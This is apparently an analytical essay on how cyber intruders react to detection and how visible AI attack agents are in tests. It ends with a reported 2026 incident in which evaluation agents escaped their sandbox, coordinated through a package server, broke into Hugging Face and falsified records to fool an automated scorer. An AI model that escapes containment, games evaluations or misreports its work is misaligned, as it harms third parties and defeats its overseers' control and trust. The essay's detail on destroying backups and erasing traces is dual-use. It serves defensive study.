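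They also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving better attacks for later. Volt Typhoon's long wait fits this warning.

### Speed, intensity and control

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker already has a working means of attack. Preparing one takes time, and Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that attackers can't prepare quickly without giving something up. Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, writes about operations that secretly take over an adversary's systems in order to disrupt or damage something. He argues that they involve a trade-off between three things:

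- speed, the time from starting the operation to producing an effect
- intensity, which covers how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control over the system and over what happens to it

An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants a larger effect needs access to more systems, which gives more victims a chance to notice. An attacker who wants more control must prepare more or attack fewer targets. Improving speed, effect or control therefore tends to worsen the other two.

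Maschmeyer tested this on five operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, and thinks the same agency was probably behind the fifth.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, with no effect on the vote | The attackers overlooked the backups |
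| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Wrong addresses made some commands meaningless |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Little sign of any |

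The last two operations make the best comparison, because Sandworm used largely the same code for both. NotPetya destroyed data and spread by itself, costing Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP. But Sandworm lost control of it, and the United States responded with sanctions. For BadRabbit, the group made the damage reversible and required victims to click on a fake software update. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and achieved very little. Even then, how well Sandworm controlled BadRabbit is uncertain, since 65% of its victims were in Russia.

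Maschmeyer also rates intensity inconsistently. He rates the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 one because its malware could in theory have damaged equipment, although the actual outage was much shorter. Yet he rates NotPetya by what it did. If he had rated both power attacks by their results, the one that took longer to prepare would have ranked as less intense. He acknowledges that none of the five cases tests his prediction that speed alone reduces intensity and control. The hurried attack on Saudi Aramco may be a better example, since Axelrod and Iliev report mistakes in its code.

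If Maschmeyer is right, hardening forces attackers either to spend longer preparing, which gives defenders more time to find them, or to hurry and risk a mistake. He advises defenders to concentrate on detecting and removing intruders and, when they can't do so immediately, to slow the intruders down and add barriers. But the extra time helps only if defenders use it. All the power companies attacked in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and none reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer concludes that the attackers succeeded mainly through luck, not stealth.

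### Objections to the trilemma

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs exist but doubts that they limit attackers as much as Maschmeyer thinks. He points out that a single operation can reach thousands of organizations, as the SolarWinds intrusion did, and that many small operations may add up. States may also have held back because they weren't willing to take greater risks. If so, past attacks would be a poor guide to a more serious conflict.

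Healey also argues for adding secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers can choose how much they need. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that secrecy is a condition for the whole operation, since an attacker has to stay hidden until the effect occurs. Healey's version seems more useful for the question of detection because it allows for an attacker who stops hiding to move faster, as the group behind the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers did. Hardening could make that kind of attacker much more visible without preventing the attack.

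On the other points, Maschmeyer answers that a larger attack isn't necessarily more useful, because attackers lose control as it spreads. He expects cyber operations to be least attractive for important and urgent goals. This seems to contradict Axelrod and Iliev, whose attackers save their best methods for when the stakes are highest. Both could be right if the attacker prepares in advance, because a 31-month project is of little use in a crisis unless it is already finished. Such an attacker has to keep access to the target while waiting, and defenders can search for the intrusion throughout that time.

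Neslony (2026), who spent more than 20 years in US military cyber operations, raises a more basic objection in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*. He accepts that the trade-off between speed, intensity and control describes how US Cyber Command has worked, but says it reflects how the command was built and is "not a law of physics". He says a few dozen people in a force of about 6,200 can consistently achieve all three because they can write and adapt their own tools during an operation. He thinks AI agents could do the slow steps, such as reconnaissance, and let ordinary operators do much of what these experts do.

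Neslony draws on experience instead of a set of cases, and some of his examples, such as locating a hostage, involve gathering information rather than causing damage. He also agrees that attacks on the scale of those against Ukraine's power grid take months or years. But Maschmeyer's trade-off applies only under given conditions, so a more skilled attacker could improve on all three and still face a trade-off at the new level. Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers but also to help defenders detect intrusions, while Healey thought only a few rich organizations could afford such defenses.

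### A later attack on the grid

Combining the two theories suggests another way hardening could change timing. If P is 0.9 a year, access has a 76% chance of lasting 31 months of preparation. If faster patching cuts P to 0.5, the chance falls to 17%. For an attack that takes two months to prepare, the same cut lowers the chance only from 98% to 89%. Faster patching should therefore favor attackers who can prepare quickly, and may lead others to choose simpler attacks.

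Sandworm has since become much faster. In October 2022 it caused another power outage in Ukraine, though Maschmeyer had written in 2021 that it had given up disruptive attacks there and gone back to spying. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) of Mandiant describe how it lived off the land, using the control system's own software to switch off substations. Security Solutions Media's *Mandiant Responds to Cyber Physical Attack on Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2023) reports that the group may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. The whole campaign took longer, since MITRE's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024) dates the first activity to June.

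Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* describes the group's wartime attacks as similar in size to its earlier ones. If so, Sandworm became much faster without losing much intensity, which supports Neslony's view that attackers can loosen the trade-off. Nothing suggests that Ukrainian patching caused the change, and the group's years of practice and the war could also explain it.

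The outage coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, as we would expect from an attacker who saves access for when the stakes are high. But according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike*, Sandworm had access to the control system for up to three months, and it may have spent most of that time preparing the attack rather than waiting.

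## What intruders do once they are noticed

Intruders often still have access for hours or weeks after defenders notice them. They can use that time to leave, work faster, make themselves harder to remove, erase their traces or destroy whatever they can reach. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out this period because it treats access as something an attacker either keeps or loses.

State-sponsored hackers, at least, used to usually leave once they were noticed, according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), which draws on the experience of Kevin Mandia of FireEye and Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the NSA. Intruders who leave at once give investigators little to write about, so the best-documented cases are probably exceptions.

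### Speeding up before a patch

In early 2021, intruders were using secret flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server software. According to Krebs on Security's timeline (2021), the security firm Volexity warned Microsoft about the attacks on February 2, and Microsoft planned to release a patch on March 9. On February 26 and 27, the targeted attacks grew into a worldwide scan for vulnerable servers, and attackers began rapidly installing backdoors on them. Microsoft released the patch on March 2, a week early.

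Volexity saw the attackers steal passwords, add accounts and copy Active Directory databases. In Dark Reading's *More Details Emerge on the Microsoft Exchange Server Attacks*, the firm's Adair says they did this "very noisily" and that it brought the patch forward. Their haste therefore helped defenders, who faced the surge without a patch for four days instead of the 11 under the original plan. But the noise came from actual break-ins, and the patch did not remove backdoors that attackers had already installed. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, estimated that more than 125,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched on March 8.

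The timing is consistent with attackers knowing their access was about to expire, but it doesn't prove that they knew. *Microsoft hurried; hackers faster* (Mehrotra and Sebenius, 2021) reports that Microsoft was investigating whether someone had leaked details of the planned patch. ReliaQuest's *Microsoft Exchange Server Exploit* reports that a group called Tick used the flaws in late February, LuckyMouse the day before the patch, and Winnti hours before it. Some of the surge may therefore have come from new attackers rather than from the original intruders speeding up.

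### Digging in

In November 2014, defenders found Russian hackers in the US State Department's unclassified network, and the hackers stayed and fought. Ledgett described about 24 hours of "hand-to-hand combat". Whenever the defenders cut the connection between the malware and the hackers' servers, the hackers set up a new one. (He dated the fight to late 2015 and didn't name either side. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that the Washington Post corrected the date and identified the State Department, and that the NSA confirmed he had misstated the date.)

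The defenders eventually expelled the hackers, but the defenders had an advantage few organizations have. The NSA was spying on the hackers' networks and could see what they were preparing. The State Department still had to shut down its unclassified e-mail for several days.

The hackers may have had reasons to stay besides the information on the network. Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017) says that Russia wanted a confrontation and was testing whether the United States would escalate. Mandia noticed a similar change in August 2014, when his company responded to a breach at a US government agency he didn't name. The hackers knew investigators were watching but stayed. Around the same time, Russian hackers began putting less effort into cleaning up their traces. If they no longer minded being seen, discovery would have deterred them much less.

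The intruders who attacked Barracuda's e-mail gateways in 2023 were more selective. These appliances filter an organization's e-mail, and a suspected Chinese espionage group had been stealing mail from some of them since at least December 2022. Mandiant, which investigated, says Barracuda discovered the group on May 19 and began sending fixes on May 21. The group changed its malware and added new ways to keep its access, and worked at a high pace from May 22 to May 24.

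On June 6, Barracuda told customers to replace their appliances immediately. According to TechTarget, the group responded by quickly installing a backdoor called Depthcharge on the appliances of selected targets. SecurityWeek reports that the surge in early June was the most intense activity of the campaign.

The group didn't do this everywhere. The campaign had compromised about 5% of Barracuda's gateways. Of those, about 5.8% had Skipjack, the most common of the new backdoors, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 2.6% had Depthcharge. Even if none had both, more than nine in ten of the compromised gateways had neither. The group seems to have saved its effort for a few valuable victims, including government bodies and technology companies.

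The group had probably prepared for discovery. Austin Larsen of Mandiant said the group had designed many of its malware families specifically for these appliances. Cybersecurity Help's *Barracuda hackers anticipated ESG patch and deployed new backdoors to maintain access* reports that the group anticipated the fixes. The FBI later warned that the fixes were ineffective and that even patched appliances were at risk.

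Intruders who respond to being noticed by installing new malware or opening new connections can become easier to detect, because each step may leave telemetry. But some do this quietly. At one BRICKSTORM victim, the intruders responded to the investigation by installing a backdoor that would stay silent for months.

### Erasing the traces

Flame was a large spying program that recorded keystrokes, screens and conversations, mainly in the Middle East. Security researchers exposed it in May 2012. By early June, its operators had sent some infected computers a command to remove it.

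The security company Symantec saw the order to remove Flame only because it had let the malware infect some decoy computers. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) explains that the order delivered a removal program, which deleted a list of files and folders and then overwrote the disk with random characters. On an ordinary computer, Flame would have disappeared without the user noticing.

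Flame's operators had also planned for being discovered. *Flame espionage malware issues self-destruct command* (Goodin, 2012) notes that Flame already contained a module for deleting itself, although the operators used a separate program that did much the same thing. According to MyJoyOnline, they couldn't remove Flame everywhere because security firms had taken over some of their servers. Nobody knows how many computers received the deletion command.

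The publicity had already revealed how Flame worked, so removing it from infected computers couldn't make it secret again. But removal could stop individual victims from learning that they had been spied on or what they had lost. Publicly exposing an intruder can therefore help future victims more than current ones, unless current victims preserve their records before the intruder reacts.

### Destroying what is within reach

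The company Code Spaces stored other people's software code on Amazon's cloud service. On June 17, 2014, an attacker flooded its servers with traffic. The company then found that someone had access to its Amazon account's control panel and had left messages there, which led to a demand for a large payment.

Code Spaces staff changed the passwords to lock the intruder out. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Code Spaces Hosting Shutting Down After Attacker Deletes All Data* (2014), the intruder had already created several backup logins and began deleting data at random after seeing staff try to regain control. By the time they succeeded, the intruder had deleted most of the company's data and backups. Dark Reading's *Code Hosting Service Shuts Down After Cyber Attack* reports that the losses included offsite backups, and the company closed.

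This is the clearest of these cases in which the defenders' response set off the damage. But the account comes only from the company, and we don't know what the intruder would have done if the staff had waited or refused to pay. The attack also shows that backups, however many there are, aren't separate layers if one control panel can delete all of them and the live data.

Ransomware gangs now routinely destroy backups. Kutscher calls this "recovery denial" and says gangs systematically attack backups, the systems that manage accounts, and the systems that run virtual machines. In one case, intruders took passwords from a backup server and used them to wipe millions of backup objects from cloud storage, along with dozens of local backups. In another, the victim kept its backups on storage that nobody could alter, so the intruders could delete only the settings that connected the backups to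 the rest of the network. The data survived, but starting the recovery took lengthy work with the supplier.

These gangs destroy backups before they reveal themselves, because a victim who can restore its data has less reason to pay. Such preparations also weaken any response by the defenders. Some intruders force password changes on administrators' accounts, which locks defenders out of the accounts they keep for emergencies. Others plant backdoors in the tools that an organization uses to rebuild its machines, so the recovery reinfects the network. One ransomware attack encrypted the victim's network logs along with its servers, which made it hard to find out what the intruders had stolen.

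### How common each reaction is

The available evidence can't establish how often intruders choose each reaction. Investigators would have to know when intruders realized they had been noticed, and can usually only infer this from a change in behavior. The table gives the closest evidence for each reaction.

| Reaction | Closest evidence on frequency | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Ledgett and Mandia considered it normal before 2014 | Two people's experience, mostly with state-sponsored hackers |
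| Speeding up | At least three named groups used the Exchange flaws shortly before the patch | They may have been new attackers |
| Digging in | New backdoors on 5.8% and 2.6% of compromised Barracuda appliances | One campaign by one group |
| Erasing traces | 24.8% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | Includes routine cleaning before anyone noticed |
| Destruction | Ransomware in 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | Includes failed attempts, and the gangs planned the damage anyway |

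Mandiant's percentages come from organizations that hired it, which probably had more serious intrusions than average. They also cover each intrusion from beginning to end, so an intruder who deleted a file on the first day counts the same as one who wiped a server after seeing the investigators arrive.

The figure for erasing traces is also probably too low, since an intruder who erases everything leaves no evidence of having done so. Destruction probably makes up a larger share of known cases than of all cases, because victims almost always notice it.

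### Evicting at once or watching first

Defenders who find an intruder can remove them immediately, or watch quietly until they know every way the intruder can get back in and then close them all at once. Immediate removal stops the theft or damage sooner, but defenders rarely know the full extent of an intrusion on the first day, and a partial removal warns the intruder.

Code Spaces is the worst case of this weakness, because its staff changed the passwords without knowing about the intruder's backup logins. CISA's red team benefited from a milder form in one exercise, rebuilding its access while the defenders removed the team from one machine after another.

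In a simple model of what watching can gain, defenders have found one of an intruder's five footholds, and each day of watching gives them an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other four. The chance that they have found all five after t days is (1 − 0.8ᵗ)⁴. Each day they watch, the intruder also has a chance of doing serious damage, which is 1% for a patient spy and 20% for a ransomware gang.

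| Days of watching | Chance of finding every foothold | Finding them all before a spy does serious damage | Finding them all before a gang does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 39% | 36% | 8% |
| 14 | 84% | 73% | 4% |
| 21 | 96% | 78% | 1% |

Watching for about three weeks works best against the spy. If the spy has already been in the network for 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions, three more weeks lengthen the stay by only about 5%. Watching almost always fails against the gang, so the defenders would do better to cut off whatever they can, even if they miss something.

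The model leaves out what the spy steals during those three weeks. It also assumes that the intruder doesn't notice the watchers, which can be hard to ensure. Kutscher points out that intruders who control a company's account system may also have access to its e-mail and chat. Defenders then have to discuss the intrusion somewhere else or risk revealing their plans to the intruder.

Real ransomware gangs give defenders little time to watch them. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, gangs that announced themselves did so after a median of five days, and they often gain administrative control within hours of getting in. Defenders often disconnect their own account system to stop the spread, which shuts down much of the business.

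Kutscher therefore recommends treating even a routine malware alert as a sign of a coming intrusion, and removing the malware before a human intruder starts using it. Removal is safest then because the intruder may have only one foothold. One company that Mandiant helped in 2025 had two intrusions that began with infected software downloads. The first intruders achieved their goal. The second group moved to other machines and created accounts, but the security team, still on alert from the first incident, removed them within two hours of their arrival.

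Some defenders can't remove intruders in secret. In May, Barracuda notified its customers of the flaw and its fixes, and in June it told them to replace their appliances. The intruders could read both announcements. In such a case, a complete remedy at the start may be better than several partial ones. Replacing every appliance in May would have been expensive and might have seemed excessive, but it would have given the intruders less time to install new backdoors.

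An intruder is much easier to remove when all of its access depends on one thing, such as the signing key that Storm-0558 used in 2023. Microsoft closed that way into every victim's mailbox at once by disabling the key.

### When detection brings harm forward

Detection is most likely to make intruders do harm sooner when they can already do serious damage, learn that defenders have noticed them, and still have access. All three were true at Code Spaces. At the company that removed the second group within two hours, the intruders were still trying to get passwords, so they could do little even if they realized they had been noticed.

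Even when detection leads intruders to do harm sooner, it can reduce the expected harm. Suppose a ransomware gang has a 90% chance of encrypting a network if nobody interferes. A clumsy attempt to remove the gang makes it encrypt the network immediately half the time and stops it the other half. The attempt therefore lowers the probability of encryption from 90% to 50%.

The result is different for an intruder who is holding access in reserve, as Volt Typhoon did. If such an intruder has a 5% chance of ever using the access to cause damage, and a clumsy removal has a 10% chance of provoking that damage, the removal doubles the risk. This is a reason to prepare the removal carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the intruder in place, because the intruder could use the access to attack during a war.

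Before revealing that they have noticed an intruder, defenders can also reduce the harm the intruder could do. The most useful precaution is a copy of the important data that no account on the network can delete. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main account system and on storage that nobody can alter. At a power station or water plant, working manual controls could serve a similar purpose. These measures make it safer to act on a detection, though they don't make intruders easier to detect.

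## How visible AI attackers are in controlled tests

AI agents have completed long, multi-step intrusions on practice networks. Where researchers recorded how the agents behaved, they were usually noisy. But most of the tests had no active defenders, and in some the agents were never told to hide, so the results are better evidence of how the agents behave by default than of how well they could avoid detection.

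### A benchmark for discretion

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether AI agents that find security flaws do so discreetly. It started with 11 real incidents in which an AI agent had found a genuine flaw in a company's software but behaved carelessly. One agent found a valid access key in a website's code, then uploaded a file containing the key to the company's server, where the key ended up in the logs.

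They built 14 small practice applications from these incidents. Each contains a flaw and a hidden piece of text that proves the agent has exploited the flaw, and each can be solved either discreetly or carelessly. Three AI models read the full record of the agent's actions and vote on whether it was discreet. The models look for six kinds of failure, including leaking passwords, destroying data, setting off defenses and making unnecessary requests.

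Dawson and Wood planned to run each of eight models five times on each task, for a total of 560 runs. They repeated some runs after technical failures, and their results cover 771 usable runs. The agents completed the task in 68% of runs, and did so discreetly in 44%. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Usable runs | Completed the task | Completed it discreetly | Discreet share of completed tasks |
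|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81% | 53.8% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 92% | 52.5% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 87% | 50.4% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65% | 41.1% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47% | 40.0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 59% | 35.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 64% | 34.8% | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 115 | 41% | 34.8% | 85% |

No model both completed its task and stayed discreet in more than 54% of its runs. This figure understates how discreet the models were, because runs in which the agent failed the task also count against it. When agents completed a task, the judges found them discreet 64% of the time.

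An agent that is discreet in this sense can still be detected. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made every existing user an administrator and then deleted all five accounts, while Trinity Large demonstrated the same flaw by creating one ordinary test account. Sol's actions were far more destructive and probably easier to notice, but a new account can also trigger an alert. The judges also saw everything the agent did, whereas a defender sees only what is logged. The applications had no live defenders, and Dawson and Wood did not test whether EDR software would catch the failures the judges found, leaving that to future work.

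The prompts never mentioned stealth either. The agents were told to investigate the application and demonstrate any flaw they found, so the scores reflect their default behavior. An agent told to hide might do much better.

The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. All three agreed on 88% of the runs, but no human experts checked their verdicts, and models with similar training could make the same mistakes. All three judges were also among the eight models tested. There is no obvious sign of favoritism, since Sol, one of the judges, tied for last place. But Sol may have scored low because it had to run with its reasoning turned off and access problems left it with fewer usable runs.

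Dawson and Wood also examined eight careless successes in detail. Some of the applications limited how many requests an agent could make, and the agents tended to look for ways around the limit instead of slowing down. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly noted that it should be careful, but it meant careful not to waste its remaining requests. In another run, Sol obtained the proof safely and then altered an existing project without good reason.

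These eight runs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such behavior is. The test setup may also have encouraged it, since commands were cut off after 30 seconds and some of the limits required a 60-second wait. Still, the runs fit the first part of the claim about layered defense, because the agents met a barrier and responded with extra activity that a defender could notice.

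### Agents against an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did tell their attacking agent to hide. They instructed it to imitate a patient, state-backed group, limit the speed of its scans, and stop to reassess if it saw signs of detection. A cyber range is a practice network for training and testing, and theirs were "dynamic" because an AI defender could change the network during the attack.

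The agent was noisy anyway, setting off many alerts by scanning the networks and guessing large numbers of passwords. The researchers conclude that their tests probably overestimate how well defenders would detect a more careful attacker.

The two most realistic networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini. In both cases, the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full documentation of the network.

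| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines fully controlled | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first run | 5 hours | 6 of 13 | – |
| Company | None, second run | 4 hours | 11 of 13 | – |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 6 of 13 | About 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 5 hours | 11 of 13 | About 20 minutes |
| Two organizations | None, several sessions | 48 hours in total | All 15, plus one outside the original plan | – |
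| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 7 hours | 0 of 15 | 32 minutes |
| Two organizations | alias2-mini | 5 hours | 0 of 15 | Never |

The defense did best on the two-organization network. The attacker's scans produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, or about 130 a minute. The Opus defender noticed, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker everywhere. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying and failing to get back in. The decoy computer in the 2007 honeypot study received little more than one login attempt a minute, so 130 alerts a minute would probably stand out even at the edge of a network.

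The smaller defender never noticed the attacker on the same network because it was watching the internal machines while the attacker scanned the outer ones. It also put its firewall rules on its own computer by mistake. The attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. An attacker can therefore be very noisy and still go undetected, as happened in CISA's exercises with human testers.

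In that run, the smaller defender did almost nothing useful, but the attacker still gained no machines in about five hours. Without any defender, the attacker had gained only three machines in its first session of about four hours, and it needed 48 hours to take the whole network. The drop from every machine to none therefore exaggerates what the Opus defender achieved.

On the company network, early detection didn't help the smaller defender. It detected suspicious connections within 20 minutes but left the default passwords in place, and later locked itself out of its computer. The Opus defender changed the passwords for the whole Windows network and blocked thousands of password guesses, but it did not change the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found one of the new passwords in its records of the defender's work, and took over the network.

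This run gives some support to the idea that hardening creates noise. After the defender changed the passwords, the attacker made 6,192 attempts to guess them. In the run where the smaller defender changed no passwords, the attacker relied more on reusing ones it had found. But the researchers didn't record a comparable count of guesses for that run, so we can't tell how much noise the new passwords added.

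These two networks had only four defended runs, one for each combination of network and defender. Chance could explain some of the differences, since the two undefended runs on the company network ended with six and 11 machines. Several of the researchers also work for CYBER RANGES or for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software.

They also tested simpler networks of six and 30 machines. Without a defender, the attacker captured all six hidden flags on the first network and 20 of 30 on the second within an hour. When defenders controlled every machine, it captured none. This is mostly evidence about locking machines down rather than detecting attackers, because the defenders on the larger network blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company couldn't do this without cutting off its own customers.

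### People and agents on the same network

None of these tests included human attackers. The closest comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws in its better configuration and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

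The study didn't measure detectability. Participants scored points for finding serious and technically difficult flaws, and none for avoiding detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so neither the people nor the agents lost anything by being noticed.

The researchers' observations don't settle whether ARTEMIS or the human testers were noisier. Both generally began by scanning the network and then probed whatever looked promising. ARTEMIS could run up to eight subordinate agents at once to investigate several machines, which could produce a conspicuous burst of activity. It also misinterpreted some results, such as by mistaking failed logins for successful ones. But in the one case that Lin and colleagues compare step by step, ARTEMIS began with lighter scans than the person did and then concentrated on particular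 machines.

The study's data may still allow a better comparison. The researchers recorded the human participants' commands and network connections every two seconds, and the agents worked from the same kind of computer. If similar records exist for the agents, someone could run both sets through the same detection software and count the alerts from each. Lin and colleagues plan to connect their logging to defensive tools in future work.

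### The UK institute's attack simulations

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how far AI agents can get in a long attack. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, with the steps grouped into nine milestones.

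According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

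A newer version did better a month later. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the institute, as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These tests measured how well models can attack, but not whether defenders would detect them. The institute says its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. A model that tried every password it found on every machine could get the same score as one that logged in correctly the first time. Because of these limits, the institute says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

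We can't tell from the number of steps alone how likely detection would be. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of detecting each of the 32 steps, they would detect 48% of complete attacks. At 5%, they would detect 81%. Some steps may also be invisible to defenders, such as working out how a program functions after copying it. The institute would need to add monitoring to its ranges to measure the real chances.

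In its April evaluation, the institute promised ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the institute was already building harder tests with active defenses.

### Are more capable models quieter?

The evidence doesn't show that more capable AI attackers are stealthier. In StealthBench, the two models that completed the fewest tasks were discreet in 85% of their successes, while the two that completed the most were discreet in only 57–58% of theirs. This pattern doesn't establish that greater capability makes agents noisier.

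But the models didn't succeed at the same tasks. On four tasks, no model ever succeeded discreetly, so a model that failed them had fewer careless successes. On four others, where discreet success was common, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded discreetly in all 40 of its runs and Trinity Large in 33 of 40. Trinity's 85% is therefore partly due to the tasks it couldn't do. A proper comparison would include only tasks that both models completed.

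Capable agents will probably become quieter even if nobody trains them to hide. In *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), agents moved through a Windows test network in two scenarios of nine and ten steps. They failed often, mostly because they issued faulty commands, mishandled passwords or ran into problems with the test environment. In the failed-attempt model, such mistakes give intruders away, so an agent that made fewer of them would produce less noise on the same route.

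However, a more capable agent may also attempt more, because it can find ways around barriers that would stop a weaker one, and each attempt may leave traces. Whether it leaves fewer traces overall depends partly on whether it tries to avoid detection. Dawson and Wood suspect that current agents are careless because their training rewards finishing the task and rarely penalizes leaving traces. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a change in training could make agents harder to detect without making them better at breaking in.

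A fair comparison of AI and human intruders would give both the same network, goal, starting access and instructions to stay hidden. Each attempt would end once defenders had found and contained the intruder. The network would need ordinary traffic for intruders to blend into, and defenders who didn't know when an attack was coming. Researchers would record whether the defenders detected each intruder before it reached its goal and how many alerts it caused. Counting alerts per hour would be misleading, since an AI agent might finish in one hour what takes a person ten.

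It would also take many more runs than these studies had. Suppose defenders caught seven of ten agents and four of ten people. If agents and people were equally detectable, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. With 40 of each and the same percentages, it would occur about 1% of the time. Hiring 40 skilled testers would be expensive, but running an agent 40 times is fairly cheap, so researchers could at least start by comparing how often the same defenders catch different models.

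## Who noticed the AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026

In most of the controlled tests, the AI agents faced no defenders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into a company that did have defenders, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intruders itself within about two and a half days, but by then they controlled several groups of its servers. OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, but did not realize that its own agents were probably responsible until nine days after it.

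### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. They worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, but could install software from a package server OpenAI ran. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

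Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents given those 198 looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for each other on the package server, which became a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

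Hugging Face concluded in its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and his colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

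Some agents falsified small parts of their own records, but they did so to mislead the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The attack therefore mostly shows how visible capable agents are when hiding from defenders isn't their main concern.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and July 13. According to its timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, many of the records came from outside its network. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet, and they used it as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that application while fighting the intrusion.

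Hugging Face's defenders therefore could not have seen all 17,600 actions at the time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 4,914 of them, or 28%, on July 9 and 10, before the agents had reached the company's production systems. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. That is a lot for one intruder, but far fewer than the 130 alerts a minute that an AI attacker set off on a practice network.

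Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The agents avoided the kind of damage that exposed the intruders at the Polish heating plant. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud systems with a setting that only simulated the result.

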